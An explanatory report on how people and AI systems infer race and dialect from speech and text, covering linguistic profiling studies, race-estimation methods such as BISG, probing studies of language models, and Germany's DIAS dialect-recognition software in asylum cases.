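# How AI systems infer race and dialect, and the unfair judgements that follow

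## What people infer from dialect and accent

Many AI systems process human language to transcribe speech, mark spoken tests, filter online posts or help employers sort through applicants. They can often identify a person's dialect from a few written sentences, a name or a short recording, and infer the person's likely race or region from the dialect, even when nobody has mentioned either. Researchers have traced several unfair results to this, including garbled transcripts, lower scores, harsher judgements of character and wrong conclusions about where someone comes from. Most of their work concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, though some covers other varieties of English, as well as German and Arabic dialects.

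People drew inferences from dialect and accent long before computers did. AI systems learn from people's writing and ratings, so it makes sense to start with the inferences people make.

### Dialect, accent and the standard

A dialect is a variety of a language, shared by a regional or social group, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. An accent is the pronunciation part of a dialect, or the traces that a first language leaves in a second. Everyone has a dialect and an accent. Standard American English (SAE) is also a dialect, which schools, employers and official bodies treat as the norm, and it owes its standing to the people who use it. The linguist Sharese King (2024) writes in *African American English and the Legal Consequences of Speaking a Stigmatized Variety* that linguists agree no variety is inherently better than another and all have equally regular grammar.

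African American English (AAE), also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE), has its own grammar, but outsiders often hear it as Standard American English (SAE) with mistakes. In AAE, "he workin'" means that he is working now, while "he be workin'" means that he usually or often works. Linguists call this use of the verb habitual "be". SAE speakers need an adverb to express the same meaning. A listener who hears habitual "be" as a mistaken "is" will misunderstand the sentence.

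Leaving out "is" and "are" follows rules too. Speakers do it only in the present tense, and broadly where SAE would allow a contraction such as "he's". They rarely drop "am", and they keep the verb at the end of a clause. King and Rickford (2023), in *Language on Trial*, find the pattern in Rachel Jeantel's testimony at the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman, who had killed her friend Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager. Jeantel left out "is" in "where he at" but kept it in "the area that his daddy house is", where an SAE speaker could not contract it either.

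Some AAE sentences look like SAE but mean something else. "She been married", with stress on "been", means that she married long ago and is still married, but an SAE listener may think the marriage is over. *Black English for Lawyers*, a primer in the *California Law Review*, gives the example of a defendant who says he "was tryna break in" but decided against it. In AAE, he most likely means that he intended to break in, but a court that hears "trying to" would take him to be admitting an attempt.

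Courts do misunderstand African American English (AAE). In *United States v. Arnold* (2007), the judges argued over the words "he finna shoot me", in which "finna" means "about to". AAE drops the verb before "finna" only in the present tense, so the tense was clear, but a dissenting judge thought the missing verb left it uncertain. In 2019, Taylor Jones and colleagues played recordings of everyday AAE to 27 working court reporters in Philadelphia who were certified as at least 95% accurate. King and Rickford report that the court reporters transcribed 59.5% of the utterances correctly and could correctly paraphrase only 33%. The recordings were clear enough, since three AAE speakers who tried thirty of them beforehand got every one right.

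American courts have sometimes taken the linguists' view. In 1979 a federal judge ruled on a suit by Black pupils in Ann Arbor, Michigan, who were struggling to learn to read. He found that the barrier was their teachers' failure to take the pupils' home dialect into account, not the difference between that dialect and SAE in itself. He ordered the school board to help teachers recognise the dialect and use it in teaching pupils to read SAE.

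### Why dialect is only a proxy for race

The linguist John Baugh defined AAE in 1996 as the English that a majority of Black Americans use. Hearing it therefore raises the odds that a speaker is Black, which makes it a proxy for race. The proxy is imperfect because many Black Americans do not speak AAE, and some people who do are not Black, a caveat that King takes from the linguist Lisa Green. There is also no single "Black accent". In *A Look at Regional Variation in African American English Accents*, Jones describes marked differences between New York, Philadelphia and Atlanta.

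The same person can also sound different depending on which identity they have in mind. *Sounding Black or White* recorded biracial people after priming them to think of either their Black or their white identity. Coders rated the speakers primed with a Black identity as sounding more Black, less informed and less confident, though no less positive in tone.

Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, point out that the sounds that mark a dialect are learned rather than anatomical, which is why one person can command several dialects. People can also infer accent from race. King and Rickford describe work by Donald Rubin in which listeners judged the comprehensibility of the same voice differently depending on whether it was paired with a photograph of a white or an Asian face.

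### Linguistic profiling

Linguistic profiling is judging a person's race, origin or character from how they speak or write. Baugh coined the term for judgements based on voice, by analogy with racial profiling by sight, and his own search for an apartment near San Francisco led to the best-known test of it. Baugh, who is Black, grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles and can speak AAE, SAE and Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans. He telephoned landlords who had advertised in local newspapers, calling each one once in each dialect, in random order and at least half an hour apart. He gave a different name and return number each time but opened with the same sentence about the advertised apartment. Purnell and colleagues then counted how often he got an appointment to see it.

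| Locality | White share of population (%) | Appointments, AAE (%) | Appointments, Chicano English (%) | Appointments, SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7 | 79.3 | 61.9 | 57.6 |
| Oakland | 32.5 | 72.0 | 58.3 | 68.7 |
| San Francisco | 53.6 | 63.5 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| Palo Alto | 84.9 | 48.3 | 31.9 | 63.1 |
| Woodside | 94.7 | 28.7 | 21.8 | 70.1 |

Calls in Standard American English (SAE) led to appointments at about the same rate everywhere. The success rate of calls in African American English (AAE) fell steadily as the white share of the population rose, and in Woodside they led to fewer than half as many appointments as SAE calls. In East Palo Alto, where Black residents outnumbered white ones, AAE calls did better than SAE calls, so how much a dialect disadvantages its speaker depends a good deal on who is listening.

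Baugh made all the calls himself and knew what the study was about, so he might have been performing caricatures. To check, the researchers played recordings of him and 20 other speakers to 421 Stanford students, who had to choose an ethnicity and a gender for each voice. The students matched Baugh's AAE to an African American man 84% of the time and his SAE to a white man 86% of the time, similar to the rates for the other speakers. This is fairly good evidence against caricature. The SAE result also shows that dialect can fail as a proxy for race, because Baugh is Black.

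A further experiment used only the word "hello" from the recordings, about 0.4 seconds long. Fifty white students in Delaware identified the dialect correctly 72% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They recognised the SAE "hello" in 88% of cases and the Chicano English one in 80%, but the AAE one in only 46%, and they mistook it for SAE nearly as often (42%). People often cite the experiment as proof that one word reveals a speaker's race, but that claim is too strong for AAE. Acoustic measurements revealed four cues, none of which reliably separated all three dialects. The best was the quality of the first vowel.

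The sociologists Douglas Massey and Garvey Lundy (2001), in *Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets*, ran a similar audit in and around Philadelphia in the spring of 1999. Their students made 474 calls about 79 rental units, using a script in three styles. White students spoke white middle-class English. Black students spoke with a Black accent and used either SAE grammar, which the team expected agents to hear as middle class, or AAE grammar, which they expected agents to hear as poor. According to the University of Pennsylvania, where the study took place, Black callers were less likely to reach an agent or to hear that a unit was free, and more likely to face an application fee. Poor-sounding Black women fared worst. They had to make two calls for every one a white man made, and agents asked them for $32 more per application on average. Agents brought up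 creditworthiness unprompted with 3% of white middle-class men, 10% of Black men and 23% of poor-sounding Black women.

Nearly half of the callers first reached voicemail, which Massey saw as a way of "letting a machine do the racial screening". If an agent never returns a message, the caller has nothing specific to complain about.

Baugh's design has one advantage over the Philadelphia audit, where different people spoke the different varieties and some may simply have sounded friendlier. The matched guise technique removes that doubt: one person records the same message in two or more varieties, and listeners, who do not know they are hearing the same person, rate each recording on traits such as intelligence or honesty. Any difference in the ratings is then due to the variety, not the voice. The psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the technique in 1960 with speakers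 of English and French, and it is now a standard way to measure attitudes that people would not admit to. It also works for varieties other than American dialects. *Avatars and humans may not elicit the same accent-related biases* summarises a British experiment in which listeners found a speaker with a standard British accent more accurate and more credible than one with a Birmingham or multicultural London accent.

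King, Vaughn and Dunbar (2022), in *Dialect on Trial*, tested how dialect affects the way listeners judge a speaker giving a criminal alibi. A 32-year-old Black professor from California recorded a two-minute account of an uneventful weekend in both AAE and SAE. The versions differed only slightly. For example, "after that I went to the grocery store" in SAE became "after that, I had went to the grocery store" in AAE. Each of 116 students heard one version. Those who heard AAE were more likely to think the speaker was Black, less educated and in a gang. Ratings of his class, credibility and trustworthiness did not differ. Most listeners identified him as Black in either version, so switching to SAE did not remove race as a possible influence on their judgements.

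In a second experiment, also titled *Dialect on Trial* (Dunbar, King and Vaughn, 2024), the same researchers told half of the listeners that the account was an alibi, and they found more effects. This time, listeners judged the speaker to have a worse character and a greater propensity for crime when he used AAE. According to *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), they also judged him more working class and less trustworthy, though neither rating had differed two years earlier. The effect on perceived criminality looks more solid than the effect on trust.

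It is less clear whether AAE changes verdicts. King and Rickford cite mock-jury experiments by Courtney Kurinec and Charles Weaver as evidence that AAE leads to more convictions. But in one of those experiments, jurors were more likely to find the SAE-speaking defendant guilty, at least in some versions of the case. Kurinec and Weaver (2021), in *Sounding Black*, themselves say only that jurors judge AAE-speaking defendants more harshly "in some circumstances". The evidence on pay points more clearly in one direction. They cite a finding that workers whom listeners can identify as Black from their voices earn 12% less than white workers, after allowing for skill, schooling and family background. This correlation does not show that voice caused the gap.

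### From listeners to machines

A language model is a program that gives every word (or, in most models, word fragment) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. After "the capital of France is", nearly all of the probability goes to "Paris". To write, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, the model's internal numbers are adjusted automatically so that the words that actually came next in an enormous collection of text get higher probabilities. The model therefore picks up associations that are common in that text, including people's prejudices. In matched guise probing, researchers give the model a message followed by "the person who wrote this is", and compare the probabilities of words such as "lazy" and "intelligent" when the message is in AAE and when it is in SAE. The model may never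 write "lazy", and Chowdhury Abdullah, who studies dialect bias in language models, says in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary testing of a model's output will not catch a bias in the probabilities. His co-author Rita Orji adds that a landlord discriminates one phone call at a time, whereas an automated system handles thousands of applications.

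Stereotyping a speaker like this is one of four ways that dialect can lead to an unfair result. A simpler one is mishearing. Speech recognition software trained on little AAE makes more errors when transcribing it, much as the Philadelphia court reporters did, and any system that uses the transcript inherits those errors. A third is learning from biased labels. If the people who label posts as abusive mistake ordinary AAE phrases for hostility, a filter trained on their labels will flag the dialect, even without a transcription error or a stereotype about the writer. Fourth, some software is designed to identify where a speaker comes from, such as the dialect recognition that German officials use in asylum cases. Its results may be wrong, or officials may trust them too much.

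The resulting harm also takes two forms. Researchers call the first representational harm, which concerns how a group is portrayed. A model that links AAE with stupidity or crime demeans the people who speak it, even if no decision follows, as did the people who called Jeantel an idiot in online comments. The second, allocational harm, concerns what members of the group receive, such as an apartment viewing, a job or a fair hearing. The alibi experiments measured representational harm, and the calls to landlords measured allocational harm. A low opinion can lead to a refusal, but measuring the opinion doesn't show that a refusal followed. Someone can also lose a job because of a transcription error, with no stereotype involved.

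## Estimating race and dialect from text

Most collections of text do not record the writer's dialect, let alone the writer's race. Researchers who want to test software on African American English (AAE) must first find text written in it, and auditors who suspect a lender of turning down Black applicants often have only names and addresses. Both use statistics to estimate the missing information. Language models form similar estimates during ordinary conversations without being asked.

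### Tweets and census data

Many studies of AAE and software rely on a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) presented in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They did not know the race of the Twitter users they studied, but some tweets came with a location. If a word appears far more often in tweets from mostly Black neighbourhoods than in tweets from elsewhere, it may well be linked to AAE.

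Blodgett and colleagues started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013. About 90 million had coordinates that they could match to a census block group, a small area with typically 600 to 3,000 residents. They looked up what percentage of the residents were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and averaged these figures over all of a user's tweets. Someone who tweeted once from an area that was 80% Black and once from an area that was 40% Black would get a figure of 60%. They call this figure a rough proxy, and say that treating it as the probability that the user is Black would take "strong assumptions". They also removed retweets, tweets with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, to concentrate on everyday conversation. That left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

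The model consists of four lists of word probabilities, one for each census category. It treats every tweet as a mixture of the four, so the same person can write differently on different occasions. At first, nobody knows which words belong to which category. The program assigns them provisionally, then goes through all the tweets 300 times and reassigns each word to category k with a probability proportional to

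P(word | k) × (n_k + 10 × c_k)

Here, P(word | k) is how common the word currently is in category k, n_k is the number of other words in the tweet assigned to category k, and c_k is that category's share of the population where the author tweets. Each pass changes the word probabilities, which changes the assignments in the next pass, until both stabilize. A tweet's score for a category is the proportion of its words assigned to that category, averaged over the last 50 passes.

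The number 10 in the formula gives the neighbourhood the weight of ten extra words. The average tweet had only about nine words, so a score reflects where people tweet as well as how they write. Words strongly associated with one category can still outweigh the location. To score a new message that has no location, the program starts by giving all four categories equal weight and uses only the words.

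The categories do not always match their names. An early version had only two, Black and not Black, and it put Spanish words in the Black category. When the researchers switched to four categories, Spanish moved to the Asian one, along with other foreign languages. They therefore released only two collections of tweets: 830,000 by users who scored at least 80% for the Black category, and 7.3 million by users who scored at least 80% for the white one.

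Blodgett and colleagues had no record of anyone's race or dialect to check the scores against, so they looked for features of AAE that linguists had already described. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the Black category as in the others. "Iont", meaning "I don't", was 931 times as common. The exception was "brotha", which people of all backgrounds seem to have adopted. Habitual "be", a grammatical feature of AAE, appeared about 12 times as often in the Black-aligned collection as in the white-aligned one. These results are good evidence that high-scoring tweets contain more AAE as a group, but weaker evidence about any single tweet. Habitual "be" and two other AAE constructions were most frequent in tweets that scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and became rarer above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter.

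A popular program for identifying languages classified 13.2% of the Black-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. When the researchers read 300 tweets that this program and Twitter's own identifier had rejected, only three were clearly in another language. Using such a program to select English tweets for an opinion survey would have excluded a disproportionate number of Black users' opinions. Combining the program with the new model raised the share of high-scoring AAE tweets that it recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5%.

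Problems arise when later studies treat the scores as if a linguist had labelled every text. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a filter for abusive language on 10,000 tweets that scored above 0.8 for the Black category and 10,000 that scored above 0.8 for the white category. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the first set and 0.15 for the second. But one of the supposed AAE tweets read only "Smh", short for "shaking my head", which has no AAE grammar and still scored 0.90 for the Black category. When a tweet has so few words, the tweeter's neighbourhood can make a large difference to the score. Ghimire acknowledges that this is a "model-on-model analysis". The two sets of tweets also differ in content, so the gap in toxicity does not cleanly measure the effect of dialect.

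The scores are even less reliable for other kinds of text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used them to look for AAE in the web pages that developers train language models on, and asked three native speakers to check a sample. The speakers found AAE features in 44.7% of the texts that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those that scored 0.9 or more. Many of the high-scoring texts without AAE features were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Raising the cut-off, which researchers usually do to get cleaner data, would have made this data worse.

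Some errors come from the location data. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018), in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, point out that people who share their location are not typical of Twitter users and may tweet away from home, and that census figures go out of date.

### Surnames and addresses

Auditors who look for discrimination in lending or health care often find that nobody recorded race. Sometimes the law is the reason: the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts lenders from collecting this information, even though it requires them to treat applicants fairly. A common solution is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address:

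P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Both quantities on the right come from the census, as *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains. P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to each group. P(place | race) is the share of a group's national population that lives in the area. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 100%.

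Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Members of the group who live in the area, per 100,000 nationwide | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Black | 35% | 8 | 2.80 | 80% |
| Other | 5% | 2 | 0.10 | 3% |

The surname alone suggests a white person, but adding the address reverses that estimate. If the same person moved to an area that is home to 4 of every 100,000 white Americans and 1 of every 100,000 Black Americans, and the third figure stayed the same, the estimate would change to 84% white and 12% Black.

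The calculation uses P(place | race) rather than the racial make-up of each area, which the census also gives, because the surname figures already reflect how large each group is nationally. An area's make-up reflects this too, so multiplying the two would count the size of the group twice and push the estimates towards white.

The formula is correct only if surname and place of residence are independent among people of the same race. This assumption would fail if, say, Vietnamese and Indian Americans, whom the census counts together as Asian, tended to live in different places. The census data can also cause errors. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

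BISG's accuracy depends on whom it is applied to. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative for fair-lending audits, reports that BISG is about 85% accurate on Florida voters. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) found that it was only 68.2% accurate on balanced samples of voters from Florida and North Carolina, with as many Black, Hispanic and Asian people as white people. A method that is good at recognising the majority does better when most people in the sample belong to it. Dasanaike also found that BISG systematically mistakes members of minorities in wealthier neighbourhoods for white people, much as in the example of the person who moved. Language models asked to classify the same voters got up to 84.7% right.

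For *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) asked 19,924 scholars who had published social science articles to describe their own identity, then compared the answers with what four programs inferred from their names without using addresses. The best program got race or ethnicity wrong for 14% of the scholars, even counting partly correct answers as correct. The error rates were between 55% and 80% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars, and for those who described themselves as "Other", but below 10% for white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars. The researchers trace the errors for Black Americans to slavery, which left many Black and white families with the same names. More data cannot fix these errors, because the names do not show which group a person belongs to.

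Marriage causes another error, because many women take their husband's surname, and if he is of another race, the surname points to his race instead of theirs. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) examined more than 38 million voters in six states that record race, using a version of BISG that also takes first names into account. The method was right for 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and for 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79% of Hispanic women. Accuracy differed little between white men and women, and was slightly higher for Black women than for Black men. North Carolina's records include some women's earlier surnames, so the effect of the surname change can be checked there. Among Hispanic women who shared the surname of a partner of another race, the method was right for 10.9% with the current surname and 50.6% with the earlier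 one.

An auditor does not need to classify every individual correctly. The person in the table can count as 0.80 of a Black applicant and 0.17 of a white one, and Lockhart and colleagues agree that the estimates work better for groups than for individuals. But errors only cancel out if they are unrelated to what the auditor is measuring. If BISG counts some Black applicants as white at random, the two groups become more alike and the gap in loan approvals looks smaller than it is. If it mainly miscounts wealthier Black applicants, who are more likely to get a loan, the remaining Black group has a lower approval rate and the gap may look larger. *STRATA* cites a finding that such errors distort measured gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

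### What language models infer unasked

Even when nobody sets out to estimate dialect or race, a language model can pick up such information while it is helping with something else. Researchers look for signs of this inside the model. As it processes a text, a language model calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It has a separate set of weights for each possible answer, and it picks the answer with the highest total. Researchers adjust the weights on examples where they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones. If the probe does well, the activations contain the information, but this does not show that the model uses it.

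Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used probes to test whether stereotypes change how a model internally represents the user. They studied three fairly small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and constructed 14,000 conversations. In each, the user introduced themselves, with or without stating their age, gender, race or socio-economic status, and then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits in six further messages. Some topics were neutral, such as bread, and others were stereotypical, such as miso soup for an Asian user.

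The researchers trained the probes only on the introductions, so they could not learn the stereotypes from their training examples. After each introduction, the researchers inserted the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", and recorded the activations at that point. One of the possible answers was "no information". The probes reached 100% accuracy in all three models, which is not surprising because the user had just stated the answer. The harder test was to apply them to conversations in which the user had not stated it.

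In Gemma, the probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of the neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian topics. In Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6% by the end of the conversation. When asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of cases. Indirect questions were more revealing. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Llama was asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture" and wrote one about Korean street food and K-pop.

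Stating one's identity helped, but it did not always override stereotypes. The probe in Gemma predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for white users who discussed topics associated with another race, users of any race with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, and non-binary users. In these cases, it predicted the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of conversations and the stated one in 23.9% to 39.3%. Llama retained users' stated identities better, though its probe still got their gender wrong in up to 38.6% of conversations.

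Neplenbroek and colleagues partly corrected this by adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the model's activations, which made that group the most likely answer in more than 77% of conversations. When the user had not stated a group, they tried steering the model towards "no information", but its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the probe results. The inserted sentence mentions race, so the results show what the model infers when race is brought up, and it might not make that inference otherwise. Also, a probe that has learned to recognise "I am Asian" may react to an Asian topic, though the festival story suggests that the probe detects more than the topic, at least in Llama.

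In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in cues to the user's race, gender or age. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Cues to a Black user changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues to a white user changed none, perhaps because the models' standard recommendations already suit the user they assume by default. The researchers then measured how much the models' activations differed within each pair. For the Black cues, a larger difference went with a larger change in the recommendations. In tests on three of the models, removing this difference while the model wrote its answer reduced the change for some models and groups, but not all. This is better evidence than a probe alone that the activations affect the answer. It still does not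 prove that the models infer race, because the cues included cultural references such as Kwanzaa, and someone who mentions Kwanzaa may well want different films.

### Telling texts apart and identifying people

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that probes can also distinguish AAE from SAE versions of the same text with more than 99% accuracy. This figure measures how well probes detect dialect when the meaning is held constant and there are only two possible answers. It doesn't show that language models can identify a writer's race with the same accuracy, because dialect is a property of the text and only a proxy for the writer's race.

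Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 130 out of 1,000 writers are Black, and that 50 of the Black writers and 10 of the other 870 write a particular message in AAE. A perfect dialect detector would flag all 60, including the 10 who are not Black. It would miss the other 80 Black writers because they were not using the dialect.

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar tested how well text predicts race. They analysed up to 3,200 tweets each from 3,937 people who had stated their race in a survey. Given a random Black user and a random non-Black user, their best text-only classifier scored the Black user higher 87% of the time. A classifier trained on Blodgett and colleagues' tweet scores did so 80% of the time, and one based on census surname figures 63%, where guessing would give 50%. But when a classifier based on word frequencies sorted users into four groups, it was right for 83.7% of them, hardly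 better than the 80.8% from labelling everyone white. The researchers concluded that their models were not good enough to use on individuals, though today's language models may do better.

However, a system can disadvantage a group without identifying anyone's race. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to choose which posts to recommend from a set of 10,000, written by 1,000 people whose race the researchers knew from a survey. The models saw only the text. All three recommended too few posts by Black authors, a shortfall of 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. After the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the shortfall remained statistically significant for only one model, made by Anthropic. For the other two, a preference for certain kinds of post could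 explain the shortfall.

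## Germany's use of dialect recognition in asylum cases

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) deliberately estimates asylum seekers' dialects to check their claims about where they come from. When an asylum seeker has no valid passport, an official records the person speaking, and a program called DIAS (from the German for "dialect identification assistant") calculates which dialect the recording most resembles. According to Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), Germany was still the only country actively using such technology in June 2026.

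### Why BAMF introduced DIAS

Since 1998, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has commissioned linguists to report on applicants' speech, based on 30-minute interviews. It never ordered many of these reports. The total for 2016 was 702, according to the federal government's answer to questions from Left Party MPs, *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018). By then asylum applications had risen sharply, and many applicants had no papers. FIfF, an association of German computer professionals, cites a 2018 BAMF estimate that 60% of applicants could not show valid identity documents.

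There was also a scandal in which a German far-right extremist known as Franco A. posed as a Syrian and obtained protection, as Manzotti recounts in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin*. In 2017, applicants challenged 73.4% of BAMF's rejections in court and won 22% of the cases. The sociologist Stephan Scheel told Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, that technology was supposed to repair the office's image and make everything look high-tech. BAMF tried out DIAS in Bamberg in 2017, put it into use that September and had run 9,883 tests by early April 2018.

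### From a phone call to a percentage

BAMF usually runs the test when a person lodges their asylum application, before the interview about why they fled. Officials may use it only on applicants over 14, and they skip it if a database shows that the person has had a Schengen visa (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026, *Registration of the asylum application*).

BAMF's staff tutorial, *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), tells the official to enter the applicant's file number and the extension of an office telephone. When the phone rings, the official hands the receiver to the applicant, who describes a picture in their mother tongue for at least two minutes. The official then presses the hash key, and the screen shows the result and whether the recording had enough speech and not too much noise. If the recording failed this check, the official should repeat it. Otherwise, the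 official sends the report to the applicant's file. Practice may be less careful. In 2018 the Left Party MPs cited a report based on a 57-second recording with only 26 seconds of speech. The government replied that it did not have that report, but it did list short recordings as a known source of error.

BAMF has not published the full design of DIAS. Verfassungsblog lists three techniques: i-vector analysis, statistics on how often each speech sound occurs, and an analysis of sentence structure. In i-vector analysis, a program typically cuts the recording into slices of about 25 milliseconds and measures how strong the sound is at different frequencies. It compares the slices with a general model of speech, built from many speakers, and summarises the differences in a list of a few hundred numbers, called the i-vector. Recordings in the same dialect tend to produce similar lists, but recordings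 made on the same telephone line do too, so developers have to correct for the effect of the line. Counting speech sounds picks up more specific differences, such as the first sound of the Arabic word for "heart", which is a "g" in much of the Gulf but a catch in the throat in Damascus and Cairo.

The program then compares the new recording with those it was trained on and gives every dialect a score. A standard way to turn scores into percentages is

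P(dialect d) = e^(score of d) / sum of e^(score) over all dialects

where e is about 2.718. With invented scores of 3 for Gulf Arabic, 1 for Levantine (the Arabic of Syria and its neighbours) and 0 for Maghrebi (that of north-west Africa), the result is 84%, 11% and 4%. A DIAS report looks much like this. But 84% would not mean an 84% chance that the applicant comes from the Gulf. It means that Gulf Arabic fits the recording much better than the other dialects for which the program has a model.

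The number of training recordings differs widely between these models. In 2022 there were 6,680 for Levantine Arabic, 1,158 for Iraqi Arabic and 614 for Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. Most came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive at the University of Pennsylvania. DIAS also had background models for 19 other languages, including Vietnamese, to help it tell the target languages from others. Nicolas Chevreux, an asylum adviser with mostly Afghan clients, complained to Mrkaja that Vietnamese had appeared in some of the analyses, which the background models may explain.

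### How often DIAS is wrong

The government says that DIAS has no error rate because its results are only indications of origin, but it publishes a "recognition rate" from its own tests. For the Arabic dialects, this rate was about 80% from 2017 to 2020 and about 85% in 2022. It reached 87% in 2023, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. When BAMF added three languages in July 2022, the rate was 73.07% for Dari and Farsi (the Persian of Iran) and 77.7% for Pashto. BAMF stopped using DIAS for Pashto in April 2023. As of June 2026, the software covered Dari, Farsi and five groups of Arabic dialects: Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf. It did not cover Kurdish, although BAMF was planning a Kurdish model in 2022.

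Tobias Bocklet, whose university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS, said in June 2024 that the software identified 86% of dialects correctly, compared with just under 77% for human experts. The university's results were still unpublished two years later, so outsiders could not check whether the experts had only the short recordings or the longer interviews they normally use.

At a recognition rate of 87%, DIAS would pick the wrong dialect for 130 out of 1,000 truthful Arabic speakers. At the 2022 rate for Dari and Farsi, it would do so for 269 out of 1,000. Counting these errors as contradictions of truthful accounts assumes that real applicants are as easy to classify as the test recordings, that the rate is the same for every dialect, and that a wrong dialect always conflicts with the country the person named. The third assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a wrong result can still fit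 the country. The first may be too optimistic, because people who have lived in several countries are harder to classify.

The proportion of false alarms also depends on how many people lie. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 Arabic-speaking applicants tell the truth and 100 falsely name a country where people speak a different dialect. On the same assumptions, DIAS results would contradict 117 of the truthful applicants and 87 of the others, if the system missed the other 13. More than half of these 204 people would have told the truth. The figure of 100 is invented, but 204 in 1,000 is close to the share BAMF recorded in 2023, when a fifth of reports did not support the applicant's account.

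| Period | Tests | Reports that supported the applicant's account (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | 79 |
| 2021 | 15,052 | 78 |
| 2022 | 29,632 | 78 |
| 2023 | 43,593 | 80 |
| First half of 2024 | 2,431 | 91 |

The last two rows come from written answers published by the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024). The government warns that staff enter the outcomes by hand and that the percentages are of limited reliability. It does not explain why the number of tests fell so sharply in 2024, when first-time asylum applications fell by only 30%. Riemer and colleagues describe the rise to 91% as an improvement in accuracy, but the figure measures only how often the report and the applicant agreed. It would also rise if BAMF tested fewer people whose dialect is hard to classify, or if fewer applicants lied.

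The figures for individual nationalities are more worrying. In the first half of 2022, reports did not support the claims of 3% of Moroccans and 4.2% of Algerians, but the figures were 29.3% for Syrians, 70.6% for Sudanese and 72.2% for Yemenis. The figure for Yemenis had been 8.7% the year before. The software has no separate model for Yemeni or Sudanese Arabic. A change in the software, or in what officials counted as a match, seems a more likely reason for the rise than a sudden increase in lying among Yemenis. Chance may also have played a part, because the government left out only nationalities with fewer than ten cases and did not say how many people the other percentages represent.

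### The dispute over its use

BAMF defends DIAS as a tool that assists officials but does not decide cases. The interviewing official uses the report in the file to prepare specific questions about the applicant's origin. If the result conflicts with the applicant's account, the official must raise this and let the applicant respond. Internal guidelines forbid officials to grant or refuse protection because of the result alone. If serious doubts remain after the interview, BAMF can in exceptional cases order a linguist's report based on a new recording. The government also believes DIAS helps to check origins early, speed up the procedure and reduce fraud. A matching result can help an honest applicant who has no papers.

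The strength of this defence depends on how officials use the report, and BAMF cannot say exactly how much weight they give it. Verfassungsblog points out that dialect is often the only reliable information on origin apart from the applicant's own statements, so the report may in practice be one of two indications rather than one of many. Manzotti doubts that an interviewer can read a negative result before hearing the applicant and not be prejudiced by it. In 2018 the government said that its training materials explained how to interpret the reports, but Derya Özkul, a researcher who has studied those materials, told Mrkaja that they do not teach staff the limits of the technology.

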